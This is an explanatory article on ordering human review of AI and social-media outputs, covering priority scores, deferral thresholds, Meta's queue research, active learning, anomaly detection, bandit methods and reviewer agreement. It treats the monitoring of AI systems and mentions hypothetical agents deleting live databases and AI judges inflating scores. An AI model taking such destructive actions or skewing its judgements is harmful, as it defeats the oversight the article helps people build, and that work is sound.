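Even the gain in repairs depends on numbers the researchers set by hand. When they raised both components of affordance by 0.2, the review-value order did slightly worse than the risk order, leaving 0.888 unrepaired compared with 0.881. With random changes of up to 0.3, the review-value order stayed ahead in 84% of trials. All the corrections came from a repair rule rather than human reviewers. The test also favoured the method, because the kind of error largely determined both the affordance score and whether the repair rule could work.

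Correction is also too narrow a goal for safety review. A reviewer who can't rewrite a dangerous answer can still withdraw it, warn the user or report the fault to the people who train the model, and the study gave no credit for any of these. A more suitable factor would be how much harm a review can still prevent. This would give an agent about to delete a database higher priority than one that deleted it last week, although the team would still need to investigate the deletion.

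### Looking for the AI judge's mistakes

A reviewer can also help by correcting the AI judge. This calls for a different order, starting with outputs whose risk is near 0.5, because the judge is less likely to be wrong as the risk approaches 0 or 1. If the risks are well calibrated, a person will change the verdict on about half of the outputs with a risk of 0.5, but only about one in a hundred of those with a risk of 0.99.

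*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compared several orders for reviewing verdicts to find the mistaken ones. In its dataset, people had compared AI models on four criteria, including task performance and safety, and named an overall winner. A simple rule predicted the winner by averaging the four criteria. Of its 26,710 predictions, 487 (1.8%) were the opposite of the person's choice.

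The researchers then asked how many of these 487 mistakes a reviewer would see under each order. One order started with the narrowest leads. Another started with conflicts, where two criteria favoured one model, one favoured the other and the fourth was tied. There were 2,222 conflicts, so the researchers used that number as their main review budget. A third used a logistic regression that they had trained on the rule's mistakes in 18,674 earlier predictions.

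| Order of reading | Mistakes caught at a 1% budget | At 8.3% (2,222 readings) | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1% | 8% | 20% |
| Narrowest lead first | 3% | 27% | 64% |
| Conflicts first | 6% | 54% | 60% |
| Logistic regression | 13% | 54% | 76% |

Conflicts did much better than narrow leads at the main budget. A model that is ahead on one criterion and tied on the other three has an equally narrow lead, but such cases contained fewer mistakes. At that budget, the trained model did no better than the conflict rule, which needed no labelled mistakes. The trained model did better at 1%, because the conflict rule doesn't rank its 2,222 cases, and at 20%, after the conflicts had run out. It also led at the main budget, by 32% to 24%, when the researchers counted a prediction as mistaken if the person had declared a tie.

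These judgements were about preference rather than safety, and Pan and colleagues counted the mistakes that reached the queue but not how many were corrected. The result still gives a new team a reasonable starting point. Until it has enough labels to train a model, the team can send reviewers the outputs on which its criteria conflict. Later, it can compare that order with a trained one at its own review budget.

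Uncertainty is a poor guide to mistakes that a model makes confidently. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of financial question answering, ranking outputs by the uncertainty visible in them and reading the top 20% caught only 7% to 25% of confident errors. Reading a random 20% would have caught about 20%. Ranking outputs with probes of the model's internal activity caught 26% to 40%, which still left most confident errors unread.

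### When a case should go to a person at all

Many teams accept the AI judge's verdict in most cases and send only the rest to people. Researchers call training a system to make this choice "learning to defer". The basic rule is to send a case to a person when the expected cost of a wrong verdict exceeds the cost of a review. If a review costs $2 and a wrong verdict costs $50 on average, a review is worthwhile when the judge has more than a 4% chance of being wrong. This assumes that reviewers are always right. If they get 2% of such cases wrong, the threshold rises to 6%.

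Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, built a rule of this kind for content moderation. They had a language model answer each moderation question with one of four codes: no, yes, not enough evidence, or unclear policy. A second, much simpler model estimated the chance that the answer was right. It used the probabilities the language model had assigned to the codes, the language model's stated confidence, and whether the chosen code was one of the two inconclusive ones. If the estimate fell below a threshold, the case went to a person. On images, video and text in several languages, the rule gave a better trade-off between accuracy and cost than any single measure of uncertainty.

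One of the two inconclusive codes is for cases with too little evidence, which go to senior reviewers. The other is for unclear policy, which prompts a change to the rules or more training for the model. This saves reviewers' time, because careful reading can't settle a case that the review policy doesn't cover. The researchers left step-by-step reasoning out of their reported results because asking the language model to do it before answering made the model overconfident.

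Bachar and colleagues set the cost of a review at 0.64 of the cost of an error. By the basic rule, a review would be worthwhile only if the model had more than a 64% chance of being wrong. Their cost formula gives a lower threshold of 32%, because it adds the cost of every missed error and also subtracts the same amount for every caught error, which counts the saving from each catch twice. In practice, they picked the threshold that gave the lowest cost on held-out data, usually near 50%. They found that changing the cost ratio didn't affect which method performed best. It would change how many cases people read, though, so a team shouldn't copy their threshold.

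They also estimated the cost of an error from the customers a platform would lose. That leaves out most of what a safety team worries about, such as harm to a child who receives the wrong dose. If an error in one category is a hundred times as serious as they estimated, the 64% threshold falls to 0.64%, and people should read nearly every case in which the judge is at all uncertain. The threshold therefore has to vary with severity, as the priority score does.

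For some categories, it may be safer to ignore the judge's confidence. In *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026), two models sorted patients' messages by urgency. Their agreement was fairly reliable when both labelled a message as manageable at home, but not when both labelled it urgent. The study recommended that people review every message labelled urgent or an emergency, whether or not the models agreed. Automatic acceptance might suit the home-care messages, with audits.

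### When the queue is already full

A fixed threshold sends reviewers the same kinds of cases however busy they are, and waiting times rise steeply as reviewers approach full capacity. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulator that Facebook, now Meta, used to plan its review queues. In one example, moving a queue to a different office raised that office's workload by 3%, from 1,601 to 1,653 hours, with 1,660 reviewer hours available. The average time to a decision rose from about 3 minutes to 22.

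Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, decide whether to involve a person based on the length of the queue. Their rule first estimates the loss that a review could avoid, which can be larger for posts that look safe on average than for posts that look borderline. Suppose half the posts of one type do harm of 0.1 and the other half do good of 0.1. The average is zero, so a fixed threshold sends these posts to people, but keeping them all would do only 0.05 of avoidable harm per post. In another type, 98% of posts do good of 1 and 2% do harm of 20. These look safe on average, but keeping them all would do 0.4 of avoidable harm per post, eight times as much.

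The rule then multiplies the avoidable loss by how long people will go on seeing the post, and admits the post to the review queue only if the result is larger than the number of similar posts already waiting. With suitable weights, a post with an avoidable loss of 5 would join a queue of 3 but not a queue of 40. A post that isn't admitted stays up or comes down according to the AI's best guess. As the queue grows, reviewers see only the posts where a wrong guess would cause the greatest loss.

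Lykouris and Weng proved that their rule's shortfall against an ideal benchmark grows with the square root of the time posts stay visible. The shortfall from using only AI or only people grows at least in proportion to that time. If posts stayed up four times as long, the bound for their rule would double, while the bound for the simpler policies would quadruple. The proof assumes that reviewers always recognise harm. The first version of the rule also takes as given how harmful each type of post tends to be, which the system would have to estimate from reviewers' labels.

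A safety team that adopts such a rule has to decide what happens to the cases it doesn't send to a reviewer. Letting an output through is reasonable when the concern is possible rudeness. If an agent tries to change a live database, the team could have the software block the action until a reviewer is free.

### Meta's review queue

Makhijani and colleagues also described how Facebook ordered its queues in 2021. Software grouped posts by features such as language and suspected violation, and gave each reviewer the highest-priority post they were qualified to judge. A simple version of the priority depended on a post's predicted views, its severity and the time needed to review it. This is close to the priority score above, with views added because a harmful post does more damage when more people see it. The software could re-sort the queue as a post spread.

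Strict sorting can leave low-priority posts waiting forever if higher-priority ones keep arriving. One formula Facebook simulated therefore added a term that grew with waiting time. If a team added 0.01 per hour to the priority score, the rude conversation at 0.09 would overtake newly arrived logs at 0.6 after 51 hours. In the simulations, a larger waiting term meant fewer missed deadlines but slower handling of the posts most likely to need escalation. This term doesn't replace an audit sample, because it picks low-scoring outputs by age instead of at random.

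The same problem arises between queues. Makhijani and colleagues simulated three groups of queues, A, B and C, with most of the valuable posts in A and C. Under a strict order, reviewers finished A before moving to B and then C. The alternative gave 60% of assignments to A and C together and 40% to B. The strict order did better when reviewers were scarce, because nearly all their time went to A. With more reviewers, the percentage split did better because reviewers reached the valuable posts in C. The graphs show the direction of these effects but not their size, because Facebook hid the figures.

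Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues (2025) give a more recent account in *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs*. Two of the researchers work at Meta, and one of them had also worked on QUEST. The August 2026 version lists three orders that platforms use. The first sorts by the probability of a violation, the second by that probability multiplied by recent views, and the third by that probability multiplied by predicted future views.

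They argue that all three ignore the value of waiting. In their example, one text post and one video arrive each period, and reviewers have time for one item. An unreviewed text does 2 units of harm per period for five periods, or 10 in total. An unreviewed video does 3 units in its first period. After that, half the videos do no harm, and the other half go viral and do 6 units in each of the next four periods. The expected harm from a new video is 15 units, so reviewers following the usual rules review every video and no texts, which leaves an average of 10 units of harm per period. If they instead wait one period and review only the videos that go viral, each video does 3 units of harm, but half the reviews become available for texts. The average harm falls to 8 units per period.

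Their practical version of this idea changes very little in the formula:

priority = probability of violation × (recent views + predicted future views, up to a cap)

The cap keeps reviewers from spending time now on a post that has only a tiny chance of getting millions of views. If the post starts to spread, its recent views rise and reviewers can read it then. Gocmen and colleagues simulated this with real view histories from YouTube and invented probabilities of violation. The capped order cut views of violating content by at least 3.6% compared with the existing orders, and it matched their results with 11% to 20% fewer reviewer hours. Gocmen and colleagues present these as gains a platform could make, not as results Meta has achieved.

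Predicted views are less useful for private AI conversations, because the only reader has usually seen the answer before a reviewer opens it. An agent that is still working is more like a spreading post, because the harm can grow while its record waits in the queue. Waiting for more evidence makes sense if the harm builds slowly, but not if the agent's next command could delete the database.

### What Reddit moderators want from a queue

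Facebook could impose one order on thousands of paid reviewers, but Reddit's volunteer moderators can sort their own queues, and they choose very different orders. Bajpai and Chandrasekharan (2025), in *Think about it like you're a firefighter*, surveyed 110 moderators of more than 400 communities. Some started with the newest items and others with the oldest. Some prioritized user reports over items that automatic filters had caught. Others scanned for dangerous content first, or chose by urgency, severity or fairness.

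Some of these differences come from different goals. A moderator who treats the queue as a daily checklist wants to clear it, so the order hardly matters. One who uses it to spot trouble across a community needs to see related reports together, but sorting by individual scores scatters them. *Modeling the Modqueue* (Bajpai and Chandrasekharan, 2024), an earlier simulation study, lists six aims that a review process might serve: urgency, workload, moderators' well-being, accuracy, fairness and agreement. The priority score covers urgency and part of the workload. A team that cares about the other four has to address them separately, for example by reserving some reading time for each language so that users of less common languages don't wait longest.

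Most of the surveyed moderators also said that they regularly left the queue to look at the surrounding conversation, the user's history or earlier decisions. Reading time in the priority score should include this checking. A one-line answer may take ten seconds to read but ten minutes to judge, so a team that estimates reading time from length alone will put too many such answers at the top.

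## Updating the order after each judgement

Whatever formula sets the first order of a queue, the team can correct that order as reviewers' labels come in.

### One label, worked by hand

The oldest method is relevance feedback, which Joseph Rocchio developed in the 1960s for searching collections of documents. A user marked some of the search results as relevant or irrelevant. The software then moved the query towards the relevant documents and away from the others, and searched again. In a review queue, the weights of a linear score take the place of the query, and unsafe outputs take the place of relevant documents:

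new weights = α × old weights + β × (average unsafe output) − γ × (average safe output)

An output's score is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight, as with the classifier. The constants α, β and γ set how much the old weights, the unsafe labels and the safe labels count.

This example uses three invented outputs with two features. One feature measures how much an output discusses drugs, and the other measures how specific its dosing advice is. The weights start at 1 for drugs and 0.5 for doses.

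| Output | Drugs | Doses | Score at the start | Score after the reviewer labels Q safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.400 |
| Q | 1 | 0.2 | 1.1 | already read |
| R | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.424 |

The reviewer reads Q first because it has the highest score, and labels it safe. With α at 1 and γ at 0.6, the software subtracts 0.6 times Q's features from the weights. The weight for drugs falls to 1 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.4, and the weight for doses falls to 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.38. P now scores 0.4 and R scores 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.38 = 0.424, so R moves ahead of P although nobody has read either. Q contains a lot about drugs and very little about doses, so the safe label lowered the weight for drugs much more.

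A step of 0.6 is large compared with a common textbook value of 0.15, which would leave P ahead of R by 0.85 to 0.63. R overtakes P only if γ is above about 0.56. With a step of 0.15, it would take four safe labels on outputs like Q to produce the same change as one step of 0.6. Small steps make the queue slower to react, but they limit the damage from one wrong label.

Rocchio's formula moves the weights equally far whether or not the label was expected, while logistic regression moves them further when it wasn't. If Q's score of 1.1 were its log-odds of being unsafe in a logistic regression, a safe label would move the weights three times as far as an unsafe one. With a few hundred labels, a team can retrain a logistic regression from scratch in seconds, and then the result doesn't depend on the order in which the labels arrived.

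### Continuous active learning

Lawyers who have to find nearly every relevant document in a large collection use a loop called continuous active learning. It is "active" because the software chooses what people label next, and "continuous" because training goes on until the review ends. Bron, van der Heijden and colleagues (2024), in *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review*, set out the steps:

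1. The reviewer supplies at least one relevant example and one irrelevant example, known as seeds.
2. The software trains a classifier on all the labels so far.
3. It ranks the unread documents and shows the reviewer the top batch.
4. The reviewer labels every document in the batch.
5. The software goes back to step 2, unless no documents remain or a stopping rule ends the review.

The relevant seed can be a description of the topic instead of an item from the collection. A safety team that has not yet found a violation could therefore start with its review policy's description of one.

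Gordon Cormack and Maura Grossman compared this protocol, continuous active learning, with simple passive learning and simple active learning in *Evaluation of Machine-Learning Protocols for Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery* (2014). They simulated the reviewer on eight tasks, four from a public evaluation of legal search and four from real legal matters. In simple passive learning, training documents are chosen without using the classifier's predictions. In simple active learning, the reviewer labels the documents the classifier is least certain about until someone decides that training is complete, and only then does the classifier rank the rest. Continuous active learning generally required the least reading to reach a given recall, and passive learning required substantially more than the active methods. With continuous active learning, the team also doesn't have to decide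 when training is complete, because the documents they read for review are also used for training.

Cormack and Grossman later developed a version called AutoTAR. As Bron and colleagues describe it, AutoTAR adds a random sample of unread documents to the training set and temporarily treats them all as irrelevant. At a base rate of 1%, about 99 in 100 of these assumed labels are correct. Reviewers read from the top, so the safe outputs they label tend to resemble unsafe ones, and without the random sample the classifier would have few examples of ordinary text.

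AutoTAR also enlarges the batch by 10% each time. A team that started with a batch of 10 would use up a budget of 500 readings in 19 rounds, compared with 50 rounds if every batch had 10 outputs. Small early batches let the first few labels correct the order quickly, when the classifier has the least training data. Later, one more label changes little, so frequent retraining matters less. ASReview, a program for screening research papers, instead retrains after every label.

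In tests on research abstracts, the best systems found every relevant paper after people had read 5% to 40% of the collection. Relevant papers made up from under 1% to 35% of those collections. If unsafe outputs are much rarer than that, reviewers could read many batches before finding a second one, and until then the classifier would have only the seed as an unsafe example. Reviewers also need a way to decide when to stop.

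### Reweighting an anomaly detector

A team with no unsafe examples can start with an anomaly detector, which needs no labels and ranks items by how much they differ from the rest. However, most unusual items are harmless. *Effectiveness of Tree-based Ensembles for Anomaly Discovery* (Das, Islam and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a security system that flags logins outside office hours. Once staff start working from home, such logins are common and innocent, but the detector keeps flagging them unless someone corrects it.

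The detector in most of these experiments is Isolation Forest, a collection of about 100 decision trees. Each tree splits the data at a random value of a randomly chosen feature and repeats this until every item is alone. Unusual items tend to end up alone after fewer splits than items in dense clusters. Each point on an item's path through a tree, called a node, adds −1 to the item's score. An item with 4 nodes on its path scores −4 and one with 12 scores −12, so higher scores mean more unusual items. The detector averages these scores over all the trees.

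*Incorporating Feedback into Tree-based Anomaly Detection* (Das, Wong and colleagues, 2017) keeps the trees fixed and uses an analyst's labels to adjust the node weights. The analyst sees the highest-ranked item and labels it anomalous or ordinary. The software then looks for weights that put the labelled anomalies above a cutoff and the labelled ordinary items below it. The cutoff is the score of the item 3% of the way down the ranking. Each labelled item on the wrong side adds a penalty equal to its distance from the cutoff, and the average penalty for anomalies counts 100 times as much as the average for ordinary items. Another penalty, for weights far from their starting values, keeps a few labels from overturning the whole ranking.

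A label affects unread items because each node covers a region of the data. Suppose the highest-ranked agent session ran thousands of commands at three in the morning, and the reviewer finds it was a routine backup. Labelling the session safe lowers the weights of the nodes on its path. Other backups share many of those nodes, so they move down the queue too. A session that deleted a database at noon shares few of them and hardly moves.

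The 2017 experiments used eight public datasets, including medical records and network traffic, in which 0.9% to 7% of the items were anomalies. A program simulated the analyst and always gave the correct label. Over 60 labels on the smaller datasets and 100 on the larger ones, feedback never reduced the number of anomalies found, usually raised it significantly, and sometimes doubled it. Real reviewers make mistakes, so their gains would probably be smaller. Updates also took longer as labels accumulated, from under a second for one label to about 40 seconds for 100 on a dataset of about 3,000 items. At that rate, an update with 500 labels would take 200 seconds, longer than a reviewer needs to read the next output, so a team would want to update after each batch rather than each label.

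The 2019 study extended the tests to ten datasets and a budget of 300 labels. On a dataset of thyroid patients, feedback found up to 3.5 times as many anomalies as the fixed ranking. When Das and colleagues started with random weights instead of equal ones, the simulated analyst had to read more items before finding the first few anomalies. Equal weights give the detector's original ranking, which already puts many anomalies near the top, so feedback only has to correct it.

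### Choosing items that differ

Reviewers who read strictly from the top of the queue can waste labels on near copies. If 20 users ask for the same poison recipe and get almost the same answer, all 20 answers may be at the top. They all need action, but the second label adds little to what the classifier learns from the first.

Das and colleagues tested a way to avoid this in the 2019 study. Their software took the ten highest-ranked items and found a small set of regions in the trees that together covered all ten. It then chose three items to show the analyst, starting with the highest-ranked one and adding others that shared as few of those regions as possible. On most datasets, these three items came from more classes than either the top three or three chosen at random from the same ten. On the datasets with reported discovery rates, the analyst found about as many anomalies as when reading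 strictly from the top.

Choosing varied items had so little downside partly because the software chose only among the ten highest-ranked items. Picking varied items from the whole pool would have meant reading many ordinary ones. A safety team could do the same with language model outputs by grouping similar outputs at the top of the queue and reading one from each group before returning to the rest. The team would still need to read the rest if each similar output had reached a different user.

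### When new outputs keep arriving

A review queue for a working AI system is never complete, because users and agents produce more outputs while reviewers read. The new outputs may differ from the old ones, for example after a model release. *Active Anomaly Detection via Ensembles* (Das, Islam and colleagues, 2018) adapts the tree method to data that arrives in blocks of 1,024 or 4,096 items, with 20 labels for each block.

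The software checks whether the trees still fit by comparing how a new block of data spreads over each tree's end points with how earlier data did. Some difference is inevitable, so the software first splits the existing data into random halves and measures how much they differ. It then sets a threshold that about 5 of the 100 trees would exceed by chance. If at least 10 exceed it, the software replaces those trees with new ones grown from the new block.

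Replacing a tree discards the weights that analysts' labels gave it, so software that replaces trees too readily loses feedback that still applies. If it replaces them too slowly, analysts keep reading from regions that no longer matter. On the public datasets that changed over time, the adaptive rule was competitive with a version that had all the data from the start.

To save memory, the software keeps only the highest-scoring unread items from each block and deletes the rest, so later labels can't raise the score of a deleted item. A safety team should keep every unread item if it has enough storage, since the first labels on a new kind of harm may show that outputs from last month also deserve review.

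### Ten analysts and redacted emails

Chung, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Implementing Active Learning in Cybersecurity*, tried the loop with real reviewers at a large financial company. The company wanted to find employees who were sending confidential material to their private email addresses. For privacy reasons, the analysts could see subject lines, attachment names, sizes and some details about the sender, but not the emails themselves. One analyst had been spending about two days a week on the task. An outside vendor had tried automatic detection, but only 4% of the anomalies it flagged were real.

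The researchers used about 320,000 emails sent over two weeks. They trained the first model on 200 emails that another team, with access to the full contents, had labelled. Ten analysts took part in eight rounds. In each round, an analyst labelled 20 emails: 14 that the model rated most likely to be anomalous, 3 whose classification was uncertain, and 3 chosen at random. The software retrained the model between rounds. Each round took an analyst about 10 minutes.

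In the first round, the analysts judged 16% of the high-risk emails anomalous, or about 2 in every 14. By the eighth round, the share was 31%, or about 4 in every 14. The rise was statistically significant (p = 0.02) but uneven. The share stayed at 16% for three rounds, reached 27% in the fifth, and dipped before the final increase.

A ranking that learned from labels would produce this pattern, but other changes could too. Every round used new emails, the analysts may have become more willing to flag emails, and no comparison group worked from a fixed ranking. The rise also measures agreement with analysts who had only partial information. On emails labelled by the team that could read the contents, precision-recall performance improved in some models, but the researchers had too few rounds and participants to measure that improvement reliably.

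Five of the analysts trained one model together, and an email counted as anomalous if at least two of them said so. Three others each trained a model alone, and the last two trained one each and swapped models halfway through. The shared model reached an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.72, compared with 0.73 to 0.81 for the models with a single trainer and 0.65 and 0.69 for the swapped pair. More reviewers per email did not produce a better ranking here, although a single shared model is weak evidence about groups in general. The five analysts agreed less as the study went on, which may have lowered the shared model's score.

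### Likely violations, uncertain cases and unfamiliar outputs

Chung and colleagues mixed three kinds of email because each reading may find a violation, and each label may improve the order of the unread outputs. The best output to read for one purpose isn't always the best for the other.

If a logistic regression is calibrated, a team can calculate the average error between its predicted risk and the next label. An output with a predicted risk of *p* is unsafe with probability *p*, which gives an error of 1 − *p*, and safe with probability 1 − *p*, which gives an error of *p*. The average error is therefore 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is 18 percentage points at a risk of 0.9 and 50 at 0.5. Reviewing outputs at 0.9 finds more harm now, but a label on an output at 0.5 will change the model's weights more on average. Choosing the most uncertain outputs to review is called uncertainty sampling.

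If the only labels are safe and unsafe, the usual measures of uncertainty all give the same order, starting with the outputs whose risk is nearest 0.5. With severity grades, they can give different orders. Suppose the classifier gives one output a 50% chance of grade 0 and a 50% chance of grade 1, and another a 50% chance of grade 0 and a 25% chance each of grades 1 and 2. The gap between the probabilities of the two most likely grades is zero for the first output and 25 points for the second, so the first is more uncertain by this measure. Entropy, which takes every grade into account, is 0.69 for the first and 1.04 for the second, so entropy ranks the second as more uncertain. A team that cares whether an output is a 1 or a 2 has reason to use entropy.

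When violations are rare, the outputs most likely to be violations are often also the most uncertain cases. If no output has a risk above 0.5, sorting by risk and sorting by uncertainty give the same order. The hypothetical ranking of 10,000 outputs had 60 unsafe ones in its top 500, so the average risk there is 12%, and few outputs would be well above 0.5. In the 2019 study, Das and colleagues similarly explain why reading from the top works. When anomalies are rare, the highest-ranked items lie close to the boundary between anomalous and ordinary, and even a false alarm helps to locate that boundary.

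The two orders start to differ once a classifier has learned to recognise a common violation. It may then give hundreds of outputs a risk of 0.99. Labelling more of them barely improves the classifier, but a safety team still has to find them, and someone may have to confirm them before the team acts. The result from legal review favours reading the likeliest items in that situation, because the purpose in court cases, as in most safety reviews, is to find the items themselves and not to produce the best possible classifier.

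Cases that the model is uncertain about are also harder for people. In the email study, the analysts' confidence in their "anomalous" labels was generally lower and more variable for emails that the model was uncertain about. The formula assumes that every label is right, so it overstates the value of labels that the reviewer half guesses. The best cases to ask about are those where the classifier is unsure but a person can tell, such as a short answer whose danger depends on a fact the reviewer knows.

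Neither order deals well with unfamiliar outputs. Suppose an agent starts to use a tool that appears in none of the labelled sessions, and the classifier gives the new sessions a risk of 0.02. The formula then gives an expected error of only 4 points from a label, so the sessions look both safe and uninformative. But there is little evidence for the 0.02, because the classifier has never been tested on that tool. The team can find such outputs by measuring their distance from the labelled ones or by using an anomaly detector. Most will be harmless, but reviewing even one can show whether the classifier's scores are meaningful for the new tool.

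A mixed batch covers all of these cases while finding only slightly fewer unsafe outputs. With a budget of 500, the proportions from the email study would give 350 likely violations, 75 uncertain cases and 75 random outputs. In the hypothetical pool, replacing the last 75 of the top 500 with random outputs would lose at most about 9 unsafe outputs, and probably fewer, because precision tends to be lower further down the list. The 75 random outputs would contain less than one unsafe output on average.

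The best mix of likely violations, uncertain outputs and unfamiliar outputs changes as the review budget runs out. A label can only improve the choice of outputs to review later, so reviewing an uncertain or unfamiliar output is more useful in the first batch than in the last. A team that will never use the labels again should fill its final batch entirely with the outputs most likely to be violations. If the labels will also help rank next month's queue, the team has reason to keep sampling uncertain and unfamiliar outputs.

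### Bandit methods

Statisticians study this choice as the bandit problem, named after "one-armed bandits", a nickname for slot machines. A gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts and learns about a machine only by playing it. Playing the machine with the best record so far is exploitation, and trying others to learn about them is exploration. In a review queue, each machine can be a category of output, and a payout is an unsafe output that a reviewer finds.

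Suppose reviewers have read 100 English outputs and found 10 unsafe, and 20 Bengali outputs and found none. A purely greedy rule would never send them another Bengali output. Yet if 5% of Bengali outputs were unsafe, a sample of 20 would contain no unsafe outputs more than a third of the time.

The simplest remedy is to pick at random in a fixed share of rounds, say one in ten, and greedily in the others. This is called epsilon-greedy, after the symbol for that share. Another remedy, called optimism, is to rank each category by the top of its plausible range, which favours categories with few labels until reviewers have read more of them.

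Thompson sampling explores in proportion to the team's uncertainty. *Scalable Exploration via Ensemble++* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a repeated cycle. The software draws one plausible set of values for the unknown quantities, chooses the action that would be best if those values were true, observes the result, and updates its range of plausible values.

In the example, the unknown quantities are the unsafe shares in English and Bengali. If every share was equally plausible before the review, the value drawn for Bengali will exceed the one for English about 11% of the time, so reviewers get a Bengali output in about one round in nine. If they find an unsafe one, the plausible range for Bengali moves up and they get more Bengali outputs. If they read 100 without finding any unsafe ones, the chance of drawing a higher value for Bengali falls below 1 in 2,000, and Bengali almost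 disappears from the queue. That result, though sensible for a gambler, is risky for a safety team because 100 safe outputs can't rule out a rare and severe harm.

Drawing plausible values is easy for two shares but takes a lot of computation for a neural network with millions of weights. A common shortcut is to keep several versions of the model and pick one at random in each round. An earlier proof required the number of versions to grow with the number of rounds multiplied by the number of possible actions, which is impractical for a large queue. Li and colleagues proved that, for linear models, their way of combining versions needs a number that grows only with the number of features multiplied by the logarithm of the number of rounds. They also extended the method to neural networks, which the proof doesn't cover.

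A slot machine can be played many times, but reviewers normally read each output once, so a judgement can only help to rank other outputs that share its features. A contextual bandit is designed for this, because it uses information about each item to predict the payout. *Bandits for Online Calibration* (Avadhanula et al., 2022) describes one that Meta used for moderating social media. Meta had many risk models, some written by hand and others learned from data, and their reliability changed as the kinds of violation changed. The bandit used reviewers' decisions to adjust how it combined the models' scores into a single ranking.

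### Combining noisy scores at Meta

Garcelon, Avadhanula and colleagues (2021), in *Top K Ranking for Multi-Armed Bandit with Noisy Evaluations*, studied a closely related problem in more mathematical detail. In each round, several classifiers score a set of posts, the software chooses the top *K* for review, and reviewers reveal how bad those *K* posts are. In the simpler version of the model, a classifier's score is the true badness multiplied by a constant, plus random noise:

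score = a × badness + noise

The best weight for each classifier is proportional to *a* / σ², where σ is the standard deviation of its noise. If two classifiers have the same *a* but one has twice the σ, the noisier one should get a quarter of the other's weight.

The software has to learn *a* for each classifier from reviewers' labels, and its estimate will be biased if those labels cover only high-scoring posts. Suppose two posts are equally bad, but noise raises the first one's score and lowers the second's. Reviewers see only the first. Over many rounds, posts whose scores are too high become overrepresented among those reviewed.

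One solution is to choose occasional batches at random and learn only from those. Garcelon and colleagues proved that, with the right share of random batches, the shortfall against ideal weights grows no faster than the number of rounds to the power of two-thirds, apart from logarithmic factors. If the number of rounds increases eightfold, this bound roughly quadruples. For 1,000 rounds, the proof uses one random batch in ten.

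The simpler model allows another solution that doesn't use reviewers' labels. If all the classifiers score the same posts, each one's average score is its *a* multiplied by the same average badness, so the averages show how the constants compare, which is enough to set the ranking. The software can calculate the averages from every post, reviewed or not, so the choice of posts for review doesn't bias them. The researchers called this method ESAG, and its bound grows only with the square root of the number of rounds.

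They tested the methods on a small set of posts that users had reported on a large social media platform, with scores from four real classifiers. The table shows the total badness of the posts chosen over 2,000 rounds.

| Method | Total badness found |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 30,076 |
| Occasional random batches, logistic model | 53,404 |
| The same, but learning from all batches | 53,419 |
| Greedy choice, linear model | 69,956 |
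| Optimistic weights, linear model | 90,768 |
| ESAG, linear model, no reviewers' labels | 90,791 |

With the linear model, optimistic weights found 30% more badness than greedy ones, which supports some exploration. With the logistic model, the greedy method did as well as the exploring ones, and learning from biased batches did no harm. Choosing between the linear and logistic models mattered more than exploring or guarding against biased batches, probably because the logistic curve fitted these classifiers badly. A team should check that its formula for combining scores suits its data before it uses many readings to explore.

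Reviewers' labels may still be needed despite ESAG's tiny lead. ESAG assumes that the noise in each classifier is known, and a team would usually need labels to estimate it. It also assumes that harmless posts score zero on average. If an AI judge added the same amount to every score, its average would rise and ESAG would give it more weight, although its scores would be no more informative. A team that reviewed even a small random sample would see that many of the judge's high scores belonged to harmless outputs.

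## How far reviewers agree about what is unsafe

A team that trains a classifier on reviewers' labels, or uses them to check an AI judge, assumes that other reviewers would have given roughly the same labels. It can test this by having two people label the same outputs independently. When unsafe outputs are rare, though, the percentage of labels that match is misleading, because the two can agree on nearly every output and still disagree about which ones are unsafe.

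### Raw agreement, kappa and alpha

Raw agreement is the share of outputs that two reviewers label the same way. Suppose Ana and Ben read the same 1,000 outputs. Each flags 50 as unsafe, including 25 that both flag.

| | Ben: unsafe | Ben: safe |
|---|---|---|
| Ana: unsafe | 25 | 25 |
| Ana: safe | 25 | 925 |

The two reviewers agree on 950 of the 1,000 outputs, or 95%, but 925 of those are outputs that neither flagged. Of the 75 outputs that at least one reviewer flagged, both flagged only 25.

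Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, allows for agreement that would occur by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If Ana and Ben each flagged 5% of the outputs at random, they would both flag an output 0.25% of the time (0.05 × 0.05) and both pass it 90.25% of the time (0.95 × 0.95), so they would agree on 90.5% of outputs by chance. They actually agreed on 95%, so kappa is (0.95 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or 0.47, about halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

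The team wouldn't notice this disagreement from Ana and Ben's totals, because both report that 5% of outputs are unsafe. If the team splits the outputs between them, its decision on each of the 50 disputed outputs depends on who reads it.

*Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme case, in which two AI judges labelled 2,691 answers by GPT-5.4-mini. The model refused nearly all the harmful requests in the test. One judge flagged 5 answers as unsafe and the other flagged 19, but only one answer was flagged by both. Their raw agreement was 99.2%, but kappa was 0.08.

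Kappa doesn't show whether reviewers flag different outputs or one is just stricter than the other. If Ana had flagged 100 outputs, including all 50 of Ben's, raw agreement would still be 95%, and kappa would be 0.64. Ana and Ben might put the outputs in much the same order and disagree only about where "unsafe" begins, which affects a ranked queue less. Zhou and colleagues found this pattern in the judges' labels for another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The stricter judge flagged 183 of the other judge's 184 flagged answers, plus 45 more. A team should therefore keep all four counts from the table as well as kappa.

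Kappa in this form compares two reviewers who have both labelled every output. Most teams have more reviewers, and each output goes to only a few of them. Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication researcher Klaus Krippendorff, can handle this:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

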